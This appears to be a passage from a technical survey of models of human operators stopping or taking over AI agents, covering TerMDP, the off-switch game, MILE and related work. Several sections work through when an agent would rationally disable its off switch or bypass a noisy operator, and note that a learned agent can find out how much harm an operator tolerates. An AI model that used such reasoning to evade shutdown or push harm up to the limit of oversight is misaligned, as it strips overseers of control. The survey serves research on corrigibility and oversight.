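In the corridor example, no harm occurs before the agent enters the hazard, so until then the chance of a stop at each step stays at ρ(−b), however certain the operator is that the agent will enter. With b = 6, the operator stops the agent before the hazard in 2.4% of runs, and all of these stops are false alarms. The formula based on expected harm gave 97% for an operator with q = 1. When the agent enters, the accumulated harm rises to 1 and the chance of a stop rises to 0.67% per step, where it stays for the rest of the run. The hazard would have to cause a harm of 6 for the chance of a stop on entry to be 50%.

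A stop can also come long after the fault that caused it. If an agent accumulates three units of harm and then behaves perfectly, its chance of being stopped stays at 4.7% per step, or 52% over the next 15 steps. A designer who examined only the agent's behavior at the moment of the stop would miss the earlier fault.

Past faults also matter to a forward-looking operator, but for a different reason. Someone who has watched the agent enter one hazard will probably raise q for the next. We can tell the two reasons apart by where the stops occur. Suppose the agent enters a hazard, then crosses an empty hall before reaching another corridor. If the operator reacts to accumulated harm, stops become more likely at once, in the hall as much as in the corridor. If the fault has only changed the operator's forecast, stops become more likely when the agent nears another hazard. An experimenter could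 also tell the operator, truthfully, that engineers have just repaired the fault, which should change the forecast but not the accumulated harm.

### Whether costs near a hazard can replace foresight

The TerMDP may still be able to account for the corridor example, because its costs don't have to mark actual damage. The learner infers costs from stops, so if operators tend to stop the agent three steps before a hazard, the learner can assign a cost to being three steps away. In one test by Tennenholtz and colleagues, based on the game Space Invaders, the simulated operator's costs came from bullets that narrowly missed the agent.

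The reply works in the corridor as long as the agent's policy stays the same. For the forward-looking operator with q = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.8, a TerMDP with b = 6 exactly reproduces the chance of a stop at every step if the cost is 3.8 on arriving ten steps from the hazard and between 0.24 and 0.31 for each further step. The accumulated cost is then 5.6 at three steps from the hazard and 6.2 at one step. We cannot tell from the stops alone whether this operator is looking ahead or has come to dislike that end of the corridor.

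The same construction works more generally if each step's harm score equals the change in the log-odds of a stop since the previous step. Negative scores lower the probability of a stop when the agent backs away from danger. The state must then include where the agent was one step earlier, which is often easy to add.

A TerMDP that keeps its old costs mispredicts stops after the agent's policy changes. Suppose engineers update the agent so that it nearly always turns away at the last step, and the operator, who knows this, now believes q = 0.1. Being three steps from the hazard then implies less future harm than before. The forward-looking formula predicts that the operator will stop 30% of runs before the hazard, while the TerMDP with its old costs still predicts 97%. After the opposite update, the old costs predict too few stops.

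Costs depend on the action as well as the state, so they can reflect a policy change that is visible in the agent's current action, such as slowing down. In the corridor, the change isn't visible until the last step. The learner can also refit the costs after each update, but it then needs new stops before it can predict anything, and the purpose of a model is often to predict the response to a new agent.

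Training an agent with fixed penalties also has a practical drawback. The agent loses 3.8 units for coming within ten steps of the hazard, even after it has learned to turn away reliably. It may therefore learn to avoid the corridor altogether, although an operator who understood its new policy would have let it through.

This does not prove that real operators look ahead. Some may watch only the distance to the hazard and ignore what they know about the agent. If so, penalties attached to positions would still predict their stops after the agent is updated. To find out, a researcher could change the agent's policy, let the operators see or hear about the change, and check whether they still stop the agent in the same places.

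### Learning the costs

The data record when stops happen but not the costs, so the learner has to infer the costs. For any candidate set of costs, the formula gives the probability ρ of a stop at each step. The learner searches for the costs that make the observed record most probable. Each step adds log ρ to the log-likelihood if a stop occurred and log(1 − ρ) if it didn't. A penalty on large costs keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

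Using the steps at which no stop occurred makes learning easier. Earlier researchers studied agents that receive one piece of feedback per run and, according to Tennenholtz and colleagues, could bound only the overall error in the estimates. With a signal at every step, the error for each state and action shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to it.

How fast it shrinks also depends on the slope of the logistic curve. The curve is steep near a 50% chance of a stop, so one more fault noticeably changes how likely the operator is to stop the agent. With b = 6, a seventh unit of cost raises the chance from 50% to 73%, but the first unit raises it only from 0.25% to 0.67%, a change the learner needs many runs to detect. Changes are also hard to detect at the top of the curve, where the operator is already almost certain to stop the agent.

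Tennenholtz and colleagues measure this difficulty by κ, the largest value of one divided by the slope across all possible histories. If the chance of a stop were always near 50%, κ would be about 4. If b is 6 and a faultless run is possible, κ is at least 405. Because the error bound grows with the square root of κ, guaranteeing the same accuracy in the second case requires about a hundred times as many visits. A patient operator is therefore hard to learn from, even if perfectly consistent.

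The theoretical algorithm, TermCRL, builds on these estimates. Before each run, it raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs, with larger adjustments for states and actions it has rarely tried. It then plans as though the adjusted estimates were correct, which leads it to explore. If the estimates were too optimistic, the next run corrects them.

They also prove a bound on TermCRL's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs about doubles it, and the average loss per run tends towards zero. The bound also grows with the square root of κ, and doubling the length of a run multiplies it by about 19. The proof assumes that the operator follows the formula.

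### TermPG and its discount factor

TermCRL keeps separate estimates for every state and action, which is impossible when the states are images. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose TermPG for such problems. It trains three neural networks to estimate costs from recent windows of behaviour, each labelled by whether it ended in a stop, and uses the lowest of the three as its optimistic estimate. TermPG then includes the accumulated estimated cost in the agent's state.

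TermPG also replaces the usual constant discount factor with the estimated chance of surviving each step, 1 − ρ(C − b), where C is the accumulated cost. With b = 6, the factor is 0.9975 for an agent with no accumulated cost and 0.5 for one with a cost of six. The agent therefore discounts future reward more heavily as its accumulated cost rises. The agent uses this factor to plan, and it doesn't describe how far ahead the operator looks.

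Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that runs longer can earn more. But the basic TermPG agent has no reason to avoid harm that the operator tolerates. If b is 6, an agent that always has two recent faults on its record faces a 1.8% chance of a stop per step, and it will accept that risk if the faults earn enough reward. An agent that estimates the operator's patience well also learns how much harm it can do before a stop becomes likely.

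### The driving experiments

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in Backseat Driver, a driving game they built. The agent drives on an endless five-lane road, where it can stay in its lane or move left or right. It earns reward for overtaking other cars, and a crash ends the run. In one experiment, a simulated passenger disliked coins on the road. Each coin the agent collected had a cost of 1, b was 6, and the passenger remembered the last 30 decisions. The agent could see the coins but had to learn from being stopped that it should avoid them.

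The other experiment used data from people. The researchers trained a driving agent without any stops, saved copies at different stages, from random driving to expert, and used them to generate more than 5,000 recorded runs. Five supervisors watched randomly chosen recordings and stopped the agent when its driving made them uncomfortable. The deliberately vague instructions referred to "continual discomfort". The supervisors made 512 stops, many of them after the agent had switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason.

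The researchers then trained a classifier on these stops and used it to simulate the passenger while training new agents. They compared TermPG with standard policy-gradient agents, which adjust their policy step by step towards higher reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total reward over five training runs for both experiments.

| Method | Coin avoidance | Stops modelled on human data |
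|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ignoring stops | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Policy gradient with memory | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for each stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| TermPG | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for each stop | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| TermPG with estimated costs subtracted from reward | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |

In the coin experiment, TermPG earned 47% more than the best standard method, although the paper's text calls this double. With stops modelled on human data, its lead over the standard agent with a penalty was smaller than either standard deviation. Only the version that also subtracts estimated costs from its reward was clearly ahead with these stops, but it did much worse than plain TermPG in the coin experiment. The discount factor seems to be important, because replacing it with a constant reduced TermPG's reward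 to 6.9 with the coins and 5.9 with the human-based stops. Halving or doubling the assumed length of the passenger's memory had less effect, changing the human-based result only to 7.2 or 8.4.

These rewards show how well an agent copes with a given passenger, but they are weaker evidence about how people decide to stop an agent. No person supervised the agents that TermPG trained, and the classifier that stood in for the supervisors couldn't change its expectations as the agents improved. The experiment therefore doesn't test changing expectations, which is where costs attached to states should fail. The researchers also plot the error of TermPG's learned costs in this setting, which suggests that the classifier added up costs. If it did, TermPG had the right model of the passenger from the beginning.

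Of the window lengths Tennenholtz and colleagues tried, 35 decisions best predicted the supervisors' stops on data the classifier had not trained on. This is the best evidence for accumulation in the human data, because it suggests that recent history helps prediction. Pointless lane changes are also hard to recognise from a single moment. But the supervisors were told to look for continual discomfort, which encouraged them to wait for a pattern. Weaving may also have led them to expect worse driving ahead. The researchers did not fit a forward-looking model to the same 512 stops, so both explanations remain possible.

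### Taking over for a fixed number of steps

In the TerMDP a stop ends the run, but a driver who grabs the wheel usually hands it back later. *You just can't go around killing people* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) changes the model so that the operator can take over at any step, control the system for h steps and then return it to the agent. Each takeover carries a penalty. The model has no running total of faults. The policies that the operator and agent follow while in control are fixed, and the operator chooses takeovers to maximize the pair's total reward.

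Menkes and colleagues leave the solution to future work, but they point out that a takeover can be treated as an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options as courses of action that last for several steps, and they allow an option to end after a set time. Its value is the discounted reward collected while it runs plus the discounted value of the state in which it ends. Writing k for the intervention cost, r_i for the reward i steps from now and V(s) for the value of state s if the operator makes the best choice from then on, the two values to compare are

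take over: −k + E[r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h V(s_h)], with the operator in control,

leave: E[r_0 + γ V(s_1)], with the agent in control.

The operator should take over when the first value is higher. An operator who leaves the agent alone now can still intervene later, and V includes that chance.

In the corridor, this makes the operator wait. Suppose k is 0.2, γ is 0.8, and the operator would also walk towards the hazard but turn away at the last step. With q = 1, taking over one step from the hazard incurs a penalty of 0.2 and avoids an expected loss of 0.8, so it is worthwhile. Three steps away, taking over immediately incurs the full 0.2, while waiting two steps discounts the penalty to 0.128, so waiting is better. An early takeover may even achieve nothing, because if h is 2, the operator hands control back just before the hazard. If q is below 0.25, the operator never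 intervenes.

Waiting until the last step is sensible only if the takeover is sure to work. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, studied a related problem in which an attempt succeeds with probability p and the person then keeps control until both sides agree to hand it back. Provided the agent doesn't itself request a handover, the operator should try when

expected future cost with the agent in control − expected future cost with the operator in control ≥ takeover cost / p.

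A lower p raises the threshold, because the operator incurs the takeover cost on every attempt but benefits only from those that succeed. It also makes waiting more dangerous. In the corridor with γ = 0.8, a takeover cost of 0.2 and p = 0.5, the second effect is stronger, and the operator should make the first attempt two steps from the hazard instead of one. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule only on simulated systems. Like the condition for h-step takeovers, it describes what an operator should do, and a model of actual people would have to add noise and mistaken forecasts.

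Menkes and colleagues show the operator a few recorded runs before supervision begins, because an operator who doesn't know the agent's policy cannot forecast the value of leaving it in control and will intervene too little or too often. An algorithm searches for the most informative set of runs, using one of three scores: how far the runs reduce uncertainty about the agent's future reward, how well they reproduce estimates of that reward, or how well a classifier trained on them predicts the agent's actions in other situations.

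In a pilot study, participants saw a summary of one agent and then tried to pick that agent out from several others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

The main study had 160 participants and used only the score based on predicting actions. The agent drove well in three of four motorway lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or, in another version, only braked. Participants watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary, each made up of five runs. They then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer, and people who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on them (p = 0.02). They were also more likely to recognise that the agent needed help in the leftmost lane.

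A rule based on accumulated harm has difficulty explaining this difference. Any patience participants lost because of bad driving in the summary would affect both scenes in a pair equally, so it could not make anyone prefer one of them. The more natural explanation is that the summary changed what participants expected the agent to do in the left lane. But the study didn't ask them to decide when to take over, and they faced no penalty for the takeover, so it doesn't show whether better forecasts would bring their timing closer to the optimal rule.

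## Stopping as a choice between halting and the agent's plan

Under the rules for taking over, the operator has to account for every later chance to intervene. In a simpler family of models, the operator ignores those chances, compares what the agent is about to do with what happens if it halts, and usually picks the better of the two.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has reason to leave its off switch usable, which requires a model of the person who might press it. In the game, the agent is considering one action, worth U to the operator. U may be negative, and being off is worth zero. The agent can bypass the operator and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the operator either lets it act or switches it off.

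A rational operator presses the switch if U is below zero and otherwise lets the agent act. A noisy operator lets it act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The β in this formula runs the opposite way from the rationality coefficient: zero means no mistakes, and a very large value means random choice. Replacing it with 1/β gives the usual convention, in which

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(βU)).

The operator makes a logistic choice between the action's value, U, and the value of halting, zero. With β = 1, the operator has a 73% chance of stopping an action worth −1 and a 27% chance of stopping an action worth 1.

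The agent is trying to maximise U as well, but it has only a probability distribution over what U might be. Its incentive to leave the switch usable is

Δ = E[U × P(the operator lets it act)] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the agent's better alternative, either acting at once or switching itself off. With a rational operator, Δ is never negative, because the operator blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. It is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be positive or negative. If the off switch triggered at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U] and would never be the better choice.

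Noise in the operator's decisions can make Δ negative. Suppose the agent thinks its action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8, and waiting for a rational operator has an expected value of 0.9, so Δ is 0.1. An operator with β = 1 judges either case correctly only 73% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.63. Δ falls to −0.17, so an agent that cares only about the operator's interests would disable the switch.

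In this example, Δ equals the operator's accuracy minus the agent's confidence. The operator must therefore be right more than 90% of the time, which requires a β above 2.2. Accuracy also depends on the stakes. If the action is worth 5 or −5, the same operator with β = 1 is right 99% of the time and Δ rises to 0.47.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

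Δ = σ² × (average slope of the operator's response) − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction is a decision that overrules what the agent would have done alone. The slope measures how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, so it is steep for an operator who responds to what is at stake. The case for waiting is stronger when the agent is more uncertain and the operator more discerning. At the other extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car can determine the right action and the toddler can't, it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

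A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the agent less sure of U. In the calculations, however, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and additional uncertainty made it less useful.

The game leaves out most of what an observer would want to predict about overrides. U summarizes the entire future in one number, so the model has no horizon, no forecast policy and no moment at which the stop occurs. The operator also knows U, apart from the noise. Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, is that the operator's response is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition on the result, alongside a sufficiently rational operator and an agent with calibrated uncertainty.

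### Operators who see less than the agent

An operator often lacks information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side its own observations. In their main example an agent has written code to delete some files. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

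| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator's best policy is to stop the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is then 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 7/4, even though the operator can no longer stop some slightly harmful code. So an agent may have reason to act without asking even when the operator is perfectly rational.

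The first arrangement is the more worrying one for anyone fitting an override model. The operator makes the best decisions the available information allows, yet half of them are wrong in hindsight. On version 1.0 the operator blocks legacy code that would have helped, and on version 2.0 the operator allows legacy code that does harm. If a modeller assumed that this operator knew the payoffs, the best-fitting β would be about 0.22, which implies choosing correctly only 55% of the time when one unit is at stake. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the operator lacked information, and better information might help more than better training.

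Giving the operator more information can also change which decisions the operator faces. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the operator at first sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The agent always asks, and the operator stops two thirds of the requests. When the operator can see the full version number, the best arrangement has the agent ask about only one of its two types of code, and the operator stops one third of the requests. The stop rate halves partly because the operator decides differently and partly because the agent no longer asks about some of its actions. A modeller who ignored these missing requests would misinterpret the fall in the stop rate.

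If the operator knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always ask without losing anything. Being asked can also give the operator information. In the file example, an operator who knows the agent's policy can infer from the question that the code must be modern. Most of Garber and colleagues' surprising results also hold when the operator ignores this clue, but for that operator, additional information can lower the expected payoff.

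Their game still lasts for one round. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts it, first with one step and then with many, to specify rewards that would keep an agent open to correction.

### Asking for a stop and getting one

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, drop the assumption that the operator follows a particular rule and allow any human policy, rational or not. Their model also separates events that the off-switch game combines: the agent acts, the operator may ask it to shut down, the agent decides whether to obey, and then it shuts down or doesn't.

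Summer Yue's agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, so a log of when its processes ended would give too late a time for her decision. A log of typed commands would miss an operator who pulled the plug instead, a case that Carey and Everitt's model also covers. Researchers therefore have to specify which of these events an override model predicts.

They also define vigilance, a minimum standard for the operator. A vigilant operator asks for a shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down, given what the operator knows. The calculation uses the agent's actual policy, so an operator who mispredicts the agent's behavior may not be vigilant. Unnecessary requests don't violate the standard, so an operator who always asks for a shutdown is vigilant.

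Better information lets an operator meet the vigilance standard with fewer stop requests. Suppose half the agents in the corridor enter the hazard, each with a value of −1, and the other half turn away and do work worth 0.2 each. Continuing is worth −0.4 on average, so a vigilant operator has to stop every agent if they can't tell the two groups apart, but only half of them if they can. The standard doesn't describe how often real people meet it, so it can't replace a model of their behaviour.

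### From one action to a planned run

Jeon and colleagues extend the off-switch game from one action to a whole run. If the operator does nothing, the agent carries out its planned trajectory. If the operator switches it off at step t, it stays where it is until the run would have ended. With r for the total reward of a trajectory, the model is

P(off) = exp(β r(frozen at t)) / [exp(β r(frozen at t)) + exp(β r(planned))].

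Freezing can do harm. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their approach with a robot that should keep off a rug. Suppose the robot is already on the rug, each step there carries a penalty of 1, and the run has ten steps left. If the robot continues, it spends three more steps on the rug, for a penalty of 3. If it stands still, the penalty is 10, so with β = 1 the chance of a stop is only 0.1%. A real operator could switch the robot off and carry it away, an option this calculation leaves out.

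Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use a different model of an emergency stop. The operator sees the planned trajectory in advance and picks a stopping time t from all the possible times, including the last one, T. The run ends at the chosen time, so a robot stopped on the rug incurs no further cost. The probability of each stopping time is

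P(t) = exp(β r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β r(first k steps)),

with the sum running over k from 0 to T. This is a softmax, the logistic rule extended to more than two options.

In the corridor, if the operator is certain the agent will enter the hazard (q = 1) and there is no discounting, the planned run has a total reward of −1. The frozen run has a total of zero, wherever the agent freezes. With β = 1, the "off" model therefore gives a 73% chance of a stop at every distance. At the same β, the softmax over stopping times gives each of the ten times before the hazard a probability of 9.6%, because each has a total reward of zero, and the remaining 3.5% goes to letting the agent enter. Raising β to 5 reduces the chance of entry to 0.07%, but the ten stopping times remain equally likely.

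The next table shows the chance of a stop at each distance if the agent is still running, with the formula based on expected future harm for comparison.

| Steps to hazard | Expected harm, α = 1, γ = 0.8 | "Off" model, β = 1 | Softmax over stopping times, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001% | 73% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 73% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 73% | 30% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 73% |

The last column rises only because fewer stopping times are left. In a corridor of 100 steps, the softmax puts about half of the stops more than 50 steps from the hazard, whereas the formula based on expected harm puts half of them within eight steps of it. The softmax also depends on how long the run continues after the hazard. Another 90 steps give the operator 90 more stopping times, and the chance of a stop before the hazard drops from 96% to 23%. Those late stops achieve nothing, but there are enough of them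 to account for most of the probability.

Neither pattern seems plausible for people. Both models assume that the operator knows the whole plan and so has nothing to learn by waiting. In most real supervision, the operator has a reason to wait, because it becomes clearer what the agent will do as it gets closer to the hazard, but also needs to leave enough time to react. The "off" model also has a problem with harmless agents. If the agent will avoid the hazard and gains nothing by continuing, halting and continuing have equal value, so the predicted chance of a stop is 50% at every step.

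The example is partly at fault, because only the hazard has any value in it. If every step also earns 0.1 for progress, the chance of a stop in the "off" model rises from 50% at ten steps before the hazard to 67% at three steps and 71% at one. In the softmax, a stop at the last time before the hazard becomes 2.5 times as likely as a stop at the first. So both models can predict later stops, but they do so because stopping early wastes work, and the modeller has to know how much the operator values that work.

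Discounting makes a stop more likely as the hazard gets closer only if it starts at the moment of decision. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses the "off" model with rewards discounted from the beginning of the run. If the hazard is ten steps from the start and γ is 0.8, entering it always counts as 0.107, so the chance of a stop is 53% even when the operator decides one step away. Discounting from the operator's current step instead gives 53% at ten steps from the hazard, 63% at three and 69% at one.

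Predictions also depend on which options the model includes. Jeon and colleagues note that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct its movement or tell it what to do. If those options were available, the stop is evidence that the operator thought them inadequate. A model that includes only halting and the agent's plan can't use this evidence, and it will probably predict too many stops when a small correction would be enough.

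### Measuring the rationality coefficient

Both models need a value for β, which researchers often just set to 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether β is worth measuring. They simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons between two runs, or stops on a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours, with a reward function that assigned a value to each colour.

In a calibration phase, the simulated person gave five responses under each of four known reward functions, and Ghosal and colleagues chose the β that made the responses most probable. The learner then received five new responses and used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward function. They compared it with a learner that assumed β = 1 and one that was given the true value. They scored each learner by its regret, the reward an agent loses by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

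When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner with the fitted β had much lower regret than the one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as the one that knew the true β. For stops, the average error in the fitted β was 0.048, slightly less than for demonstrations (0.054) or comparisons (0.06). But the simulated people chose their stopping times with the same softmax that the learner assumed, so the test shows that calibration can recover β if people follow the model, but not whether real people follow it.

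Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people by discounting later rewards. For stops, fitting β then improved results only slightly, and not significantly. Fitting helped more with demonstrations from short-sighted people, but it didn't help with those from optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. That is a bad sign for supervision, because an optimistic operator presumably stops the agent too rarely, and β can describe only errors that go in both directions.

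Their study with real people had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants found easy. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The study supports measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, but it did not include stops, so it provides no value of β for people pressing a stop button.

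### The cost of overestimating it

If there is no good estimate of β, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing too low rather than too high. They support this advice with simulations and three propositions.

One proposition states that if the operator never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and the claim fails once it is included. In the corridor, suppose the hazard's true penalty is 1 and the operator always stops the agent in time. If the learner assumes β = 1, a penalty of 1 gives each observed stop a probability of 9.65%, but a penalty of 2 gives it 9.87%, so the wrong penalty has the higher likelihood. A weaker claim holds, which is that the true reward function always makes a correct choice at least as probable as a random pick would. Correct feedback therefore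 can't be strong evidence against the true reward function when β is low.

The other two propositions concern the effect of raising the assumed β, which makes the learner more confident. At β = 0 it ignores the feedback, and at very high values it rejects every reward function under which the operator's choice wasn't the best. If the operator made a mistake, the rejected functions include the true one. Under the true reward function, the learner assigns a mistaken choice a probability of at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse the choice was than the best option. For a loss of 1, the bound is 37% if the learner assumes β = 1 and 0.7% if it assumes β = 5.

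A calculation for the corridor shows how much damage this can do. If the operator's true β is 1 and the hazard carries a penalty of 1, the operator stops the agent in time in about 27 runs for every run in which it enters the hazard. The learner considers only two possibilities, that the hazard carries a penalty of 1 or that it is harmless. Each timely stop is evidence for the penalty, and each missed stop is evidence that the hazard is harmless.

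| β the learner assumes | A timely stop multiplies the odds of a real hazard by | A missed stop divides them by | Timely stops needed to outweigh one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 135 | 52 |

With an assumed β of 0.5 or 1, the 27 timely stops outweigh the miss, and the learner's estimated probability that the hazard is real approaches 1. With an assumed β of 5, the miss outweighs the stops, and the estimate falls toward 0 as the number of runs grows. The operator's occasional lapses then lead the learner to ignore the hazard, even though the operator stopped it from entering 96% of the time.

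A learner that could consider any cost would make a smaller error. The predicted stops depend only on the product of β and the cost, so the learner would infer a cost of 2 if it assumed β = 0.5 and a cost of 0.2 if it assumed β = 5. It would then be too cautious with the lower β and reckless with the higher one.

Underestimating β also has a drawback. Ghosal and colleagues report in an appendix that it increased the error in the inferred reward values, although it hardly affected regret. The size of a penalty often doesn't change the best route across a grid, but it matters more when an agent has to decide how much harm a given benefit justifies.

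The advice also applies only to learning from feedback, and following it in the off-switch game could be dangerous. Suppose the agent that is 90% sure its action is good faces an operator whose true β is 3. The operator is right about 95% of the time and Δ is 0.05, so the agent should leave the switch alone. If the agent assumes that β is 1, it calculates a Δ of −0.17 and bypasses a competent operator. A designer who uses one model of the operator both to learn from stops and to decide when to defer can't choose a β that is cautious for both.

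### How much a stop reveals

A stop gives information only about the path ahead, so it narrows down the possible reward functions less than a comparison does. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, stops left the largest range of possible reward functions, both with five pieces of each type of feedback and with unlimited feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest range with five pieces of each type, and comparisons left the smallest with unlimited feedback.

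A simulated grid with lava was an exception. Standing on lava carried by far the largest penalty. When the teacher picked queries at random, agents trained on stops had lower regret in new layouts than agents trained on comparisons. The stops clustered just before the lava, whereas two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in whether they touched it.

Stops may be the better feedback when one danger matters far more than anything else, but this depends on people stopping the agent close to the danger. If operators spread their stops evenly along the approach, as the softmax over stopping times predicts for the corridor, most stops would be much weaker evidence of which thing ahead the operators feared.

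## Taking over when the agent's next action looks worse

An operator who can take over can do the job properly, which is better than just halting the agent. The benefit of a takeover is how much better the operator's action would be than the agent's next one. In value-gap models, a takeover becomes more likely as this difference grows. The most fully developed of these models is MILE, which Korkmaz and Bıyık designed for robots that learn from the person watching them.

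### The MILE formula

MILE compares action values. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and it depends on who acts afterwards. If the operator's own choice would be a_h, the chance of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ((Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − k) / σ).

Here a_r is the robot's action, E averages over what the operator thinks the robot may do, k is the intervention cost and σ is the size of the random error. MILE also treats the operator's choice of action as noisy, giving each action a_h a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a_h)). It then averages over these actions to get the overall chance of a takeover.

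In the example of the robot moving towards a jar, suppose that steering around the jar is worth 0 and hitting it is worth −3 if it is glass and −0.5 if it is plastic. The operator thinks the robot will hit the jar with probability 0.8, and k and σ are both 1. An operator who would steer around the jar takes over with probability 92% if it is glass and 27% if it is plastic. Averaging over the mistakes the operator might make lowers these probabilities to 88% and 22%.

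The operator has to forecast a_r because they can't see the robot's next action in advance. Some earlier methods let a person inspect each proposed action before the system carries it out. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this unrealistic for robots, because an arm movement is hard to convey without performing it, and checking every movement would take too long. Because the operator relies on a forecast, they also take over from robots that were about to do the right thing. In the corridor with q = 0.5, an operator one step from the hazard can't tell the safe agents from the unsafe ones and takes over from both equally often.

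The forecast in MILE covers only the next action. The mental model is a policy that predicts an action for every state, but the formula uses it only in the current state. Q accounts for what happens after that.

### Learning from takeovers and their absence

The robot has no access to the operator's values, Q, or to the operator's forecast. Because the operator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), the difference between two action values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities under the operator's policy. The learner can therefore replace Q with a policy network, which is also the policy the robot is meant to follow. A second network represents the operator's mental model.

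Training uses two equally weighted errors. The first is the formula's error in predicting whether the operator was in control at each step, and it adjusts both networks. The second is the policy network's error in predicting the operator's actions during takeovers, and it adjusts only that network. Steps without a takeover contribute to training through the first error, because the formula makes them probable only if the action the operator expected from the agent was nearly as good as the operator's own.

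This inference depends on how accurate the operator's mental model of the robot is. An operator may leave a robot alone because its action is good or because they wrongly expect a good one, and in situations where nobody ever takes over, the data can't distinguish these cases. An operator who trusts the robot too much would teach it that its mistakes are acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's mental models are accurate and leave the effects of inaccurate ones to later research.

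Using log-probabilities also makes the intervention cost hard to interpret. The differences depend on how sharply a policy concentrates on its most likely action, so the researchers chose k and σ separately for each task. They set k to 3 in a simulated lunar landing and to 150 in a task where a robot arm presses a button, but this doesn't mean that taking over requires fifty times as much effort in the second task. The ratio of k to σ is more informative because it determines the chance of a takeover when the robot's expected action is as good as the operator's. That chance is 0.13% per step in the lunar landing but between 21% and 33% in the four robot-arm tasks. At 24%, the value for the physical robot, an operator would have a 94% chance of taking over at least once in ten steps, even if the robot's expected action were as good as the operator's at every step.

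### How MILE performed

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested the method with simulated operators on the lunar landing and three arm tasks. These operators followed the MILE formula, with an expert policy for their own actions and a mental model trained on 100 runs of the initial robot. After one round of training, MILE had or tied for the highest success rate in every task. When trained over 20 one-episode rounds, it matched the expert within ten and then surpassed it. As with the stop-feedback learner, the simulated operators behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

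In the physical task, a robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole, and a person with a game controller could take over at any time. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved.

A study with ten participants, aged 20 to 28, tested the formula itself on the same task. Each participant watched three runs of the initial robot and then supervised it, with no instructions on how often to intervene. They controlled the robot about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted the takeovers better than a rule that always predicts no takeover and better than a neural network trained on the data from earlier rounds.

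This is evidence that the formula captures something about people, but both competitors were weak. The neural network had very little to learn from at first, with only two episodes per round. The researchers did not compare the formula with a rival theory, such as one based on expected future harm or accumulated mistakes. The task also suited the assumption that the mental model is accurate, because the participants and MILE's mental model started from the same three runs.

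### Who acts after the next step

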